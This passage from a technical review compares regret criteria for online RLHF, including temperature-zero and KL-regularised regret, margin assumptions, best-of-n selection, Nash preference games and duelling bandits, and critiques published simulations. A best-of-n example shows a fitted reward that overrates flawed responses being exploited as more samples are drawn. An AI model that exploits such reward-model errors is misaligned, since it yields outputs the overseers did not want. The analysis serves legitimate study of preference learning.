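Suppose the two responses are still equally likely and η = 1, but the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. For small gaps, the earlier large-sample approximation gives the estimated gap a variance of about 8/t. The learner often ranks the responses wrongly until about round 8/Δ², where Δ is now the size of the true gap, and it loses Δ each time it does so. The expected loss summed over all rounds is about 4/Δ.

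| True gap | Temperature-zero regret over 10,000 rounds | Temperature-zero regret with no limit on rounds | KL-regularised regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.035 | 75 | 114 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 400 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 4,000 | 9 |

(These are approximations, and they are rough for the first few rounds.)

With a gap of 0.1, KL-regularised regret grows without bound while temperature-zero regret stays bounded, but KL-regularised regret takes about 10^17 rounds to reach the same level. Over a fixed number of rounds T, the gap that produces the most regret is about 3.5/√T, and that regret is about 0.75√T. Other gaps produce less because larger ones are easier to detect and smaller ones add less regret per mistake.

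Even a better learner couldn't avoid regret growth of order √T in the worst case. With a gap of 0.01, annotators prefer the better response 50.25% of the time. Even if the learner compared the two responses in all 10,000 rounds, the standard error of that percentage would be 0.5 points, twice the 0.25-point lead.

KL-regularised regret behaves differently because, under a strong penalty, such a mistake adds only about ηΔ² per round, as in the lower-bound argument of Ji and colleagues. Temperature-zero regret contains no penalty, so a mistake adds Δ per round whatever the value of η. With Δ = 1/√T, the total over T rounds is about η for KL-regularised regret and √T for temperature-zero regret.

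The like-for-like comparison, for two responses and a fixed η, is then:

| | One fixed reward with a margin Δ | Worst case over bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-zero regret | Constant, of order 1/Δ | Order √T |
| KL-regularised regret | Order log T | Order log T, up to a further logarithm |

The contrast "constant against logarithmic" compares the top left entry with the bottom right one. The reversal in the right column depends on holding η fixed, because once η exceeds about √T, the worst-case KL-regularised regret is of order √T.

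The bound in Kang's theorem also grows much faster than 1/Δ as Δ shrinks, at a rate of 1/Δ⁴ up to a logarithmic factor in this example. For a class containing every gap of either sign with size between 0.1 and 1, the bound is about 40 billion, while the regret is about 40 when the true gap is 0.1.

### A near-tie at a few prompts is enough

The margin has to hold at almost every prompt, which may be harder to satisfy than a margin at any single prompt. Suppose each prompt is a number x drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the true reward gap between responses A and B is x, so A is better whenever x is positive. The learner knows the gap except for a constant shift θ, whose true value is 0.

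If the learner's estimate of the shift is θ̂, it chooses wrongly only for prompts between 0 and −θ̂. The loss at such a prompt x is |x|, so the average loss is θ̂²/4. The error is squared because a smaller error affects fewer prompts and the loss at those prompts is also smaller. At η = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the squared error is about 9.3/t, so temperature-zero regret grows like 2.3 log T, compared with 1.1 log T for KL-regularised regret in the same problem.

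Here regret grows logarithmically under both criteria, and temperature-zero regret is about twice as large. An exact tie occurs only at the prompt x = 0, which has probability zero, but there are prompts arbitrarily close to it.

### A margin for the true reward alone

The class in the two-response table contains every gap from −1 to 1, so it has no uniform margin. The regret at a gap of 0.1 still stays bounded, because a nonzero true gap is enough to bound it.

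This seems to hold for any class that meets Kang's compactness and continuity condition, including the usual parametric ones. If the true reward has a margin of Δ, the learner chooses an inferior response only if its fitted reward is off by at least Δ/2 somewhere. By compactness, every candidate reward with an error that large predicts comparisons worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed amount. Greedy sampling keeps generating every response, so evidence against those candidates accumulates steadily, and the probability of fitting one of them falls exponentially. These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so the expected temperature-zero regret stays bounded.

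The limit now depends on the true reward. Without a margin for every candidate, the true gap could be arbitrarily small, so a single limit may not cover the whole class. But the result applies to connected classes where the learner has something to find out. It also fits Kang's simulation better than the published theorem does. Kang acknowledges that the simulation's fitted class includes the zero reward and so violates the margin condition, which holds only for the true reward.

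### What is known about greedy contextual bandits

Kang relates bounded regret to earlier results on contextual bandits, where varied contexts can substitute for exploration. Those results mostly concern linear rewards, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the context and action, and the weights are unknown. The learner observes noisy reward scores and incurs ordinary regret for the actions it takes.

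The bounded results in this literature are for learners that explore. Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, proved one for a learner with an exploration bonus. Their condition is that the features of the best actions, taken over all contexts, span the whole feature space. Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved a version that holds with high probability, given a margin for the true reward only. Their argument runs as follows:

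1. The margin limits the number of inferior actions in t rounds to about log²t, so the learner takes best actions in nearly every round.
2. Because the best actions span the feature space, these rounds give information about every weight, and the uncertainty in all directions keeps falling.
3. After a finite time, the uncertainty is smaller than the margin, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

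Papini and colleagues prove that the spanning condition is also necessary, and *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (2022) restates this result for feature sets without redundant dimensions. A learner with bounded ordinary regret must almost stop taking inferior actions, so it has to learn everything it needs from the best ones. In a bandit with K unrelated actions and no contexts, playing the best action gives no information about the others, so the learner has to keep checking them and its regret grows at least like log T.

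The distinction can depend on contexts that hardly ever occur. Hao and colleagues note that removing a very rare context can change the long-run growth rate, even though the learner would rarely encounter it in any realistic number of rounds.

For purely greedy learners, the guarantees are weaker:

- Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, showed that a greedy learner with two actions needs no exploration if the contexts are diverse enough. Papini and colleagues give the resulting rate as log T. Their version of the diversity condition is demanding: with d features and finitely many contexts, it requires at least 2^d of them, or more than a million for 20 features.
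- *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (2018) assumes that random noise perturbs the contexts, and proves a bound of order √T, up to logarithms.

None of these works proves bounded regret for a greedy learner, so they are only a loose precedent for Kang's theorem. Temperature-zero regret is easier to bound for a different reason. It counts only the response that the learner ranks first, so the inferior responses that greedy sampling keeps generating provide data without adding to the regret. No spanning condition is needed because the reference policy already provides varied responses.

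### Are small differences worth counting?

Kang defends the margin by arguing that reward models can often merge differences in quality too small for people to perceive. Labels for pairs of nearly equal quality are unreliable. Kang also points to economic models in which people treat options as equal when they are similar enough.

This is reasonable as a description of single judgements, but the formal condition requires one best response that beats every other response the reference policy can produce. A language model that can write a good 300-word answer can also write it with one synonym swapped or one comma removed, and at least one of these variants will almost always be about as good. The theorem also requires continuity, so if responses can be arbitrarily similar to the best one, their rewards must approach its reward, and no margin is possible. Text is discrete, so the two conditions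 don't strictly contradict each other, but any margin is likely to be tiny.

Merging near-duplicates into groups is hard because a long series of edits, each too small to notice, can turn an excellent answer into a poor one. If every two responses with an imperceptible difference go in the same group, the excellent answer and the poor one end up together. Rounding the rewards to fixed levels avoids this, but creates artificial jumps between neighbouring responses on either side of a cut-off, which the annotators' choices will not match.

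Exact ties are less of a problem. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, many responses tie for best, which violates the condition as Kang states it. But choosing any of them loses no reward, so a margin between correct and incorrect responses should be enough. The assumption is most plausible for such tasks and least plausible for open-ended writing.

The argument about imperceptible differences is a better reason to change the criterion than to make an assumption about rewards. One could ignore any loss smaller than a tolerance τ. A learner whose fitted reward is within τ/2 of the truth everywhere never chooses a response worse than the best by more than τ, so under the compactness and continuity condition the expected number of rounds with a larger loss is finite. This needs no margin and allows any number of near-duplicates. But applying the same tolerance to KL-regularised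 regret would bound it too. By the variance formula, the shortfall in a round can exceed τ only if the fitted reward is off by at least √(2τ/η) somewhere, and the expected number of such rounds is also finite.

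## Which other criteria separate learning from exploration?

Temperature-zero regret leaves out exploration by scoring only the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Other criteria leave it out by scoring a final policy, a recommendation made after training, or a choice among several drafts. Where no reward function fits people's preferences, the benchmark also has to change.

### Sample complexity

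Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to reduce its final policy's shortfall to ε. It doesn't measure how bad the learner's responses are along the way.

In this version of the two-response example, η = 1, the true gap is 1, and the reference policy generates both responses in every comparison. By the earlier approximations, the Gibbs policy fitted to n comparisons has an expected shortfall of about 1/n. The learner therefore needs about 100 comparisons for ε = 0.01 and about 1,000 for ε = 0.001.

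Older proofs gave a rate of 1/ε² instead. Zhao and colleagues trace this to a bound of the form

shortfall ≤ 2C · (root-mean-square error of the fitted reward under π₀),

where C is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) that any policy can reach. The error falls like 1/√n, so the bound falls below ε only once n is of order C²/ε². In the example C is 2, and the bound requires about 400,000 comparisons for ε = 0.01. The squared-error argument brings the rate down to η/ε. According to the lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove, this faster rate is available only when ε is below about 1/η. For a less accurate policy, some problems still require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

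The faster rate still depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. In the two-stage learner's bound of η²D² + η/ε, the coverage constant D² is only an added term. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound with a local constant, the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most 2ηB, where B is the largest possible reward. With 1,000 equally likely responses, unrelated rewards and η = B = 1, such a policy can put 38.6% of its probability on a single response, so the local constant is 386. This is smaller than the D² of 1,000, but it multiplies η/ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two-stage bound is 2,000 comparisons and the local bound is 386,000. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a local constant could be an added term instead.

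A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity. KL divergence is convex, so a policy that picks one of the T deployed policies at random falls short of the optimum by at most Reg(T)/T. The reverse conversion gives a much weaker bound. Suppose the learner in the example explores with the reference policy for n rounds, at a regret of 0.120 each, and then commits to the fitted policy. Over 10,000 rounds, the best n is about 289 and the total regret is about 68, compared with about 12 for a greedy learner that keeps updating. In general, exploring first and then committing turns a 1/ε sample complexity into regret of order √T, while a learner that updates every round can reach log T.

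Sample complexity is the right criterion when paid annotators supply the comparisons and the developer releases one model at the end. The two-stage learner suits this situation because it changes the response-generating model only once, and Zhao and colleagues note that collecting feedback while a language model is being updated is expensive. The learner must still approximate the whole soft optimum. Kang proves that on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons from the reference policy are enough if only the top-ranked response matters and there is a margin.

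### Simple regret

Simple regret replaces the final policy with a final recommendation. After collecting data, the learner names one response â(x) for each prompt, and its simple regret is

E[ max_a R(x,a) − R(x, â(x)) ].

If the learner recommends the response with the highest fitted reward, its simple regret equals its temperature-zero regret in a single round. Cumulative temperature-zero regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the simple regret the learner would have had if training had stopped after that round. Kang acknowledges that the criterion is not new and cites two papers on contextual bandits, by Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) and Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023). The second paper's algorithms explicitly trade simple regret against cumulative regret.

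The two conflict because a learner that avoids an inferior option also stops learning about it. Suppose two options have rewards that differ by 0.5, each observed with noise of variance 1. The learner has 1,000 rounds and decides in advance how often to try the worse option.

| Tries of the worse option | Cumulative regret | Chance of recommending it | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | about 1 in 10^15 | practically 0 |
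| 55 | 28 | 0.016% | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 13% | 0.07 |

Over T rounds, a learner with logarithmic cumulative regret tries the worse option only about log T times, so its chance of recommending the wrong option falls polynomially in T. By contrast, this chance falls exponentially for a learner that gives each option a fixed share of the rounds, though its cumulative regret is linear.

With KL-regularised regret and a fixed η, the conflict between low regret and exploration largely disappears. The soft optimum keeps generating inferior responses, so a greedy learner collects data on them without adding to its regret. The conflict returns when η is large. With a reward gap of 1 and η = 10, two responses drawn from the soft optimum differ in only about one round in 11,000, while two drawn from an evenly split reference policy differ in half of the rounds. For someone who needs only the ranking,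 it is then better to collect comparisons from the reference policy and ignore KL-regularised regret.

Simple regret suits a test phase that ends before anyone relies on the answers. It is a poor fit for a product that keeps sampling from a random policy after training, because users never see the recommendation it scores.

### Best-of-n selection

Many systems use best-of-n sampling instead of sampling once or finding the highest-scoring response of all. The natural criterion is the expected true reward of the best response minus that of the response returned. Kang mentions a 2025 analysis of this kind of selection by Huang and colleagues, who hold the reward model fixed and study coverage, the effect of n, and reward hacking.

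To see why those matter, suppose a policy gives an excellent response (reward 1) 10% of the time, an ordinary one (0.5) 89.9% of the time and a flawed one (0) 0.1% of the time. The fitted reward is exact except that it gives flawed responses a 2.

| Responses drawn | Regret with exact scores | Regret with fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 38 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.10 |
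| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.63 |

With exact scores, regret arises only when the draws include no excellent response, so more draws always help. The number needed depends on coverage. If only one response in 1,000 were excellent, the system would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including one. With fitted scores, the system does best at 38 draws. Beyond that, more draws mostly raise the chance of including a flawed response, which the system then selects.

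Temperature-zero regret corresponds to unlimited draws, and here it is 1, the worst possible value. KL-regularised regret at η = 1 is 0.005, because the Gibbs policy gives flawed responses only 0.4% of the time. A fitted reward can therefore look nearly perfect under KL-regularised regret and useless under temperature-zero regret. Best-of-n regret falls anywhere between the two, depending on n.

Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that best-of-n sampling from the reference policy can compete with a well-tuned reinforcement-learning method in open-ended conversation. If a model will be deployed this way, it makes sense to measure regret at the n that will be used. This regret is calculated without regard to how the reward model's training data were collected.

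### Preferences that no reward explains

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No reward function fits this cycle, so there is no best response or soft optimum to compare with. The KL-regularised game introduced earlier takes their place. Its value is

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − (1/η) KL(π₁‖π₀) + (1/η) KL(π₂‖π₀).

The first player wants a high value and the second a low one. At equilibrium both use the same policy, called the Nash policy, and the value is one half. A learner's regret adds up its shortfalls from that value against the strongest opponent in each round:

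game regret = Σ_t [ ½ − min_{π₂} J(π_t, π₂) ].

If each response's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the Nash policy, the Gibbs policy for those rewards is the Nash policy itself. For the cycle above, with η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Their win rates against it are 0.60, 0.47 and 0.41. As with the soft optimum, matching this randomness adds no regret. A policy that always answers A has a regret of 1.02 per round, nearly all of it due to the KL penalty. Without the penalty, its regret would be 0.1, because an opponent that always answers C beats it 60% of the time.

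Wu and colleagues credit Ye and colleagues (2024) with a result that implies regret of order √T for a learner that explores with optimism. Wu and colleagues improve the rate to log T with greedy sampling, in which the learner fits a preference model, computes the model's Nash policy and samples from that policy. The proof is difficult because the strongest opponent changes whenever the learner's policy does. They therefore fix the opponent at the best reply to the current policy, and compare the learner with the policy that does best against that same opponent. The regret measured this way is at least the true regret, because the best policy against any opponent has a value of at least one half. With the opponent fixed, the win rate against it acts as an ordinary reward, so the squared-error argument applies.

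The dependence on η is less settled. Wu and colleagues state a factor of e^η, while Wang and colleagues obtained e^(3η) for greedy sampling with general preferences. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* quotes Wu and colleagues' bound with a factor of e^(9η). At η = 1, these factors are 2.7, 20 and 8,100.

**Beyond KL.** That last paper, from February 2026, obtains a rate of log²T for any strongly convex regulariser, without the Gibbs formula. Its model gives each response d features and lets the preference between two responses depend on a matrix Θ that changes sign when the responses swap places, which allows cycles. The main step goes as follows:

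1. Let X be the learner's shortfall in one round, e the error in its estimate of Θ, and D the distance between its policy and the opponent's best reply.
2. When a policy plays against itself, the errors cancel by symmetry. To leading order, X is therefore at most a constant times e·D.
3. Strong convexity makes D² at most a constant times ηX, because an opponent that moves far from the learner's policy incurs a large penalty unless it gains a lot.
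4. Combining the two gives X ≤ constant · e√(ηX), and hence X ≤ constant · ηe².

The regret bound is of order ηd⁴ log²T / c, with no exponential factor in η. Here c measures how well a known exploration policy covers every direction of the feature space, and 1/c is at least d. With 10 features, d⁴/c is at least 100,000, so the theorem establishes the rate but gives no useful figure for a realistic run. The exploration policy supplies the second response in every round, which is excluded from the regret. The same paper analyses a learner that explores first and then commits. This learner's regret is of order √T, as the conversion from sample complexity suggests, but the bound depends less on the number of features.

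**Log T without the exponential factor.** *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order ηd log T for a method called BENPO, where d here is the eluder dimension of a finite class of preference models. BENPO computes a Nash policy and pairs it with an explorer that searches for responses to each prompt whose outcome is still uncertain. The bound covers only the Nash policies, so the explorer's responses don't count towards the regret. The paper measures the "duality gap", which is exactly twice the shortfall defined above.

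Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound depends exponentially on η. The February bound has the coverage constant c in place of the exponential factor, although Nan and colleagues write that both earlier results depend exponentially on η. BENPO improves on the February result by removing the coverage assumption. All three methods assume a routine that solves the fitted game exactly, and Nan and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reach logarithmic regret without one.

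Methods that developers can run update the policy in small steps without ever solving the game. Nan and colleagues prove that one of these, INPO, can fail when the penalty is weak. On at least one problem, with 95% probability, its shortfall stays above a constant until it has used about 0.0125·e^(η/4) samples, which is 900 million at η = 100. Their own incremental method, ENPO, avoids the exponential factor and has regret of order √T. But T counts updates, and update t uses on the order of t³ comparisons. Reaching an average shortfall of 1/√T therefore takes about T⁴ comparisons, and reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁸. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size, but a regret bound is a poor measure of how much data learning takes if a round can contain any number of comparisons.

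In an appendix, Kang extends temperature-zero regret to general preferences by scoring each response on its win rate against the Nash policy. The learner chooses the response with the highest fitted win rate, and its regret is the highest true win rate of any response minus the true win rate of the one it chose. In the cycle, choosing A gives zero regret and choosing C gives 0.19.

This is the setting of Kang's margin-free result for M candidate preference models, which bounds the total over any number of rounds by

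1 + (M − 1)/(e^κ − 1), with κ = e^(−2η)h,

where h measures how differently the candidates predict comparisons between responses from π₀. If the only alternative to the true cycle is the same cycle reversed, the bound is about 41 at η = 1. As in a finite class of rewards, the regret of the deployed policies is bounded too.

The extension measures something narrower than the original does. With a true reward, the top-ranked response is the best whatever it is compared with. In the cycle, the response whose temperature-zero regret is zero still loses to C 60% of the time. The score is meaningful if the opponent is the Nash policy, but it doesn't measure whether a fixed response would do well against every alternative.

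The February paper distinguishes four kinds of game regret, depending on whether they count one player or both and whether the opponent may change every round. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and in every nine rounds the learner answers A four times, B once and C four times. Against any fixed opponent it wins exactly half the time on average, so its regret against the best fixed opponent is zero. If the opponent may change every round, it replies C to A, A to B and B to C, and the regret is 2.4 for every nine rounds. Measuring regret against a fixed opponent is enough if the developer will deploy a mixture of all the policies, because the mixture here is the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. If each round's policy has to be good by itself, the opponent must be allowed to change.

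### Duelling bandits

Duelling bandits, the older theory of learning from comparisons, also counts both players. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) describes the usual regret as the total difference between the losses of the two compared options and the loss of the best one. To have zero regret in a round, a learner must compare the best option with itself, and it learns nothing from that comparison.

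This regret also counts a learner's fixed randomness. In the two-response example, the better response beats the worse one 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above even. A learner at the soft optimum for η = 1 gives the worse response 27% of the time, so each response adds 0.062 to the regret on average. With two responses per round, the regret reaches about 1,240 over 10,000 rounds, although the learner's KL-regularised regret is zero.

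The meaning of "best" depends on the preferences. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, but the cycle of A, B and C has none. A Borda winner has the highest chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random, and one always exists. In the cycle, the Borda winner is A, with a score of 0.6, even though C usually beats it. With a uniform reference policy and η close to zero, the Nash policy is nearly uniform, so Kang's win-rate score is close to the Borda score.

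Learning Borda scores adds regret because it requires comparisons with random opponents, most of which are inferior. Tsuchiya and colleagues let preferences change arbitrarily over time and have the learner show a uniformly random pair with probability ρ. These random pairs add regret of about ρT, and errors in the K scores estimated from them add about √(KT/ρ). The total is smallest when ρ is about (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this rate.

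The analysis also covers tasks with H successive steps, where the pair shown affects what happens next. For example, two recommendations can change what a user looks at afterwards. The best achievable regret is then larger by a factor of H^(1/3), because an informative comparison can also leave the user in a worse state for the remaining steps.

Like averaged regret, duelling-bandit regret suits services that show users both responses.

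### The criteria side by side

"Exploration" here means responses the learner generates to gather information, and "fixed randomness" means the randomness that remains when it knows the true preferences.

| Criterion | What it scores | Does exploration count? | Does fixed randomness count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised regret | Every deployed policy, against the soft optimum | Yes, unless a separate uncounted policy explores | No |
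| Ordinary regret | Every deployed policy, against the best response | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature-zero regret | The top-ranked response after each round | No | No |
| Sample complexity | The final policy, against the soft optimum | Only as comparisons used | No |
| Simple regret | The final recommendation for each prompt | No | No |
| Best-of-n regret | The highest-scoring of n draws | No | Yes, but less as n grows |
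| Game regret | Every deployed policy, against its strongest opponent | Only for the counted player | No, if it matches the Nash policy |
| Duelling-bandit regret | Both responses in every comparison | Yes | Yes |

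## What do the experiments show?

In simulations, Kang measured temperature-zero regret, while Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured KL-regularised regret. None of them reports both for the same runs, so the claim that one levels off while the other keeps growing is still supported only by theory. Experiments with language models usually report benchmark scores, which don't measure either kind of regret.

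### Temperature-zero regret over 200 rounds

Kang borrowed a test problem from Wu and colleagues. A prompt x is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1, and so is each of the six responses a. The reward is xᵀWa, where W is a 5 × 5 matrix of unknown weights. The learner fits these 25 weights to the comparisons, keeping each between 0 and 1. The reference policy gives all six responses equal probability.

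Kang ran greedy sampling 50 times at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, with 200 rounds per run, and estimated the temperature-zero regret after every round on 4,096 prompts. At all three values, the regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. The total regret then stayed nearly flat, although the learner was still sampling its responses at random.

Kang discloses several limits:

- A script discarded random problems until it found one whose best response led by at least 0.2 at all 20,000 prompts. It accepted the 47th, where the smallest lead is 0.27. Even with only six responses, then, the first 46 problems failed the test.
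- The fitted class violates the margin condition, as noted earlier, and the numerical optimiser only approximates the exact fit that the theorem assumes.
- The curves for online DPO coincide with those for greedy RLHF because they plot the same data under a second label. They illustrate the equivalence but provide no separate evidence about DPO training.

The chosen problem is probably also easier than one would expect with 25 unknown weights. For a typical prompt and matrix, the reward is the sum of a response's five numbers, each multiplied by about 1.25. The best response leads the runner-up by an average reward of 1.90, so its numbers add up to roughly 1.5 more. Because the fitted weights cannot be negative, a response with such large numbers will score well under most fitted matrices, even if the individual weights are badly wrong.

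A curve that flattens within 200 rounds also doesn't show whether regret is bounded or grows logarithmically. In the earlier two-response example with η = 1, KL-regularised regret is about 6 after 100 rounds and 7 after 200. It never stops growing, but on an ordinary chart it would seem to level off too. Plotting the rounds on a logarithmic scale would help, because logarithmic growth then appears as a straight line.

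Kang could have computed KL-regularised regret from the same runs. With six responses, the KL identity gives this regret exactly from the true matrix and each fitted matrix. Extending the earlier large-sample approximation from one unknown gap to 25 unknown weights gives an expected regret of at least 25η/t in round t. At η = 1, total regret would eventually rise by at least 58 with every tenfold increase in rounds. But 200 comparisons are too few for this approximation to be reliable, so it cannot replace measuring the regret directly.

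### How fast does the offline regret fall?

In a second simulation, Kang studied offline learning, in which all responses come from the reference policy, and measured the temperature-zero regret of a reward fitted to the first n comparisons. Kang repeated this with 200 independent datasets, evaluating each on 16,384 prompts.

Kang then fitted two curves to the average regret at the 91 sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. An exponential curve had an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.875 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.656 for a curve proportional to 1/n. Kang concludes that exponential decay describes the regret better over this range.

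However, the exponential curve is more flexible than the 1/n curve because its rate of decay can be adjusted as well as its height. A fairer comparison would use A/nᵇ, where the exponent b is also adjustable. Its fit can be calculated from the published coefficients and errors, which determine the variance of the log regret (1.83) and its covariance with log n (−0.78).

| Curve | Adjustable constants | R² on a log scale | Typical error on a log scale |
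|---|---|---|---|
| A/n | 1 | 0.656 | 0.793 |
| A·exp(−cn) | 2 | 0.875 | 0.478 |
| A/nᵇ, with b about 2.2 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

The power law fits better than the exponential. The simulation therefore supports a decline faster than 1/n, but it does not favour exponential decay over a faster polynomial one. None of these R² values is a formal test, because neighbouring sample sizes share most of their data.

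The regret is also very small throughout this range. The fitted exponential falls from about 0.0001 at n = 100 to 0.0000015 at n = 1,000. Since every wrong choice has a regret of at least 0.27, the value at n = 1,000 corresponds to at most 18 wrong choices among 3.3 million evaluations. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on a few unlucky datasets, and Kang marks the sample sizes where fewer than ten of the 200 datasets had any regret.

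Kang also fitted rewards to as many as 2,000 comparisons, but the published curve stops at 1,000. At 2,000, the power law predicts nearly 50 times as much regret as the exponential, so the data beyond 1,000 might help to tell them apart.

The same figures show that a flat cumulative curve proves little. If regret per round followed the fitted 1/n curve, the total would grow logarithmically, but by only 0.014 for each tenfold increase in rounds. Choosing the second-best response at one average prompt adds 1.90, more than a hundred times as much. Growth this slow would be invisible on a chart that also includes the mistakes of the first few rounds.

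### Simulations of KL-regularised regret

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic exploration on their version of this problem, with η = 1. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimistic learner added an exploration bonus with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. For general preferences, an exact optimistic method was too hard to compute, so they chose the second response by a tournament of size one or three among draws from the current policy. A tournament of size one involves no selection, so that baseline seems to draw both responses from the current policy.

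Over five runs, all the methods had similar regret curves, with greedy sampling slightly higher by the end. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the worse constant in their bound for greedy sampling. That constant includes a factor of e^(2η), or 7.4 at η = 1, so the small difference suggests that the bound greatly overstates the extra regret from greedy sampling in this problem.

In the reported experiments, greedy sampling also converges at η = 2 and 3. However, the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the reward formula as written averages about 3. Because the Gibbs policy depends only on the product ηR, these values of η correspond to weaker regularisation than they would in the theorem, unless the code rescales the rewards.

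Wang and colleagues found the opposite in the simulation described earlier, where greedy sampling had less regret than KL-UCB under a strong penalty. Their learner observed reward scores instead of preferences, which may account for some of the difference.

The comparison between greedy and optimistic learners may also depend on the size of the optimistic learner's exploration bonus. Wu and colleagues' proof uses a confidence width with a coefficient of √(4e·log(NT/δ)), where N is the number of candidate rewards. With 100 rounds and a 5% failure probability, this exceeds 9 even if N is 1. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 are far smaller. A small bonus can improve the data while barely changing the policy, but a bonus large enough for the proof to hold may raise regret for a long time.

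Neither simulation distinguishes logarithmic from bounded regret. Wu and colleagues compare the shapes of their curves without fitting a growth rate. Their reward class is continuous, so a much longer run should in principle show logarithmic growth.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the regret of greedy sampling stays bounded because there are only five candidate reward functions, and the same holds for any finite class. Even a longer run could not have shown regret growing without limit. The experiment also mixes two regimes. Ji and colleagues place the boundary between them at η = √(T/K), which is about 41 for T = 5,000 rounds and K = 3 responses. Half of the tested values of η lie above this boundary, where KL-regularised regret behaves much like ordinary regret.

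### Exploration in a language model

Nan and colleagues tested exploration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They trained it with DENPO, a simplified version of their method ENPO. They did not train it with BENPO, their other method, for which they prove a stronger guarantee, logarithmic regret.

DENPO adds two things to ordinary iterative training. An extra term in the loss keeps the new policy close to the previous one, and a second policy, the explorer, supplies one of the two responses in each training pair. In theory the explorer should look for responses whose outcome is uncertain. That search is too expensive for a language model, so Nan and colleagues train the explorer on a simpler objective, whose exact solution is proportional to

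π_{t−1} · (π_t / π_{t−1})^(1/b),

where π_{t−1} and π_t are the main policy before and after its latest update, and b is an adjustable constant. If b is below 1, the explorer moves further in the direction of that update. If b is 1, it equals the updated policy. The formula contains no measure of uncertainty, so a good result for DENPO would not show that uncertainty-based exploration works.

Of the two baselines, INPO is closer to greedy sampling because it trains on its own responses without explicit exploration. The other is XPO, the optimistic version of DPO from 2024. Each method ran for three iterations with 20,000 prompts per iteration. Another model, Skywork-Reward-V2, provided the preference labels.

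The table shows average scores over three training runs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's response to a fixed competitor's, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. MT-Bench is a judge's score out of 10. Nan and colleagues use η for the step size, so the second column gives their penalty weight in this report's notation.

| Method | η | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
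|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | – | 34.8% | 28.6% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1% | 40.8% | 6.91 | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 400 | 53.7% | 45.8% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step | 400 | 52.0% | 44.3% | 6.93 | 50.7% |
| INPO, eightfold step | 1,600 | 30.2% | 26.8% | 5.38 | 17.7% |
| DENPO, eightfold step | 1,600 | 58.3% | 47.9% | 7.04 | 55.1% |

At the default setting, DENPO scores slightly below INPO on every benchmark. DENPO does better with larger steps, while INPO gets worse and eventually scores below the untrained model. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 4.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval with the smaller judge, 2.1 with the larger one, and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Its MT-Bench lead of 0.05 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

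Nan and colleagues attribute this result to stabilisation and active exploration together. DENPO adds both at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The term that keeps the new policy close to the old one seems at least as likely as exploration to explain why DENPO can take larger steps without deteriorating. The methods also differ in how they choose training pairs. INPO generates eight responses per prompt and keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest reward differences, while DENPO trains on one pair for every prompt.

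INPO, which does not explore explicitly, achieves about 80% of DENPO's best improvement over the untrained model on AlpacaEval with the smaller judge. XPO explores explicitly and generates twice as many responses, but scores lower than INPO. Exploratory methods therefore don't consistently score higher or lower than non-exploratory ones in the table. XPO's lower score doesn't show that exploration is harmful, because XPO and INPO use different losses.

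INPO's success also shows that a worst-case theorem may be a poor guide to how a particular model performs. At η = 400, Nan and colleagues' failure result for INPO covers more than 10^41 samples. In the experiment, INPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.8% to 53.7% with 480,000 generated responses. The theorem assumes a problem where the reference policy almost never gives the informative responses, but a model already trained on instructions probably gives useful responses often enough.

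### Was the extra computation responsible?

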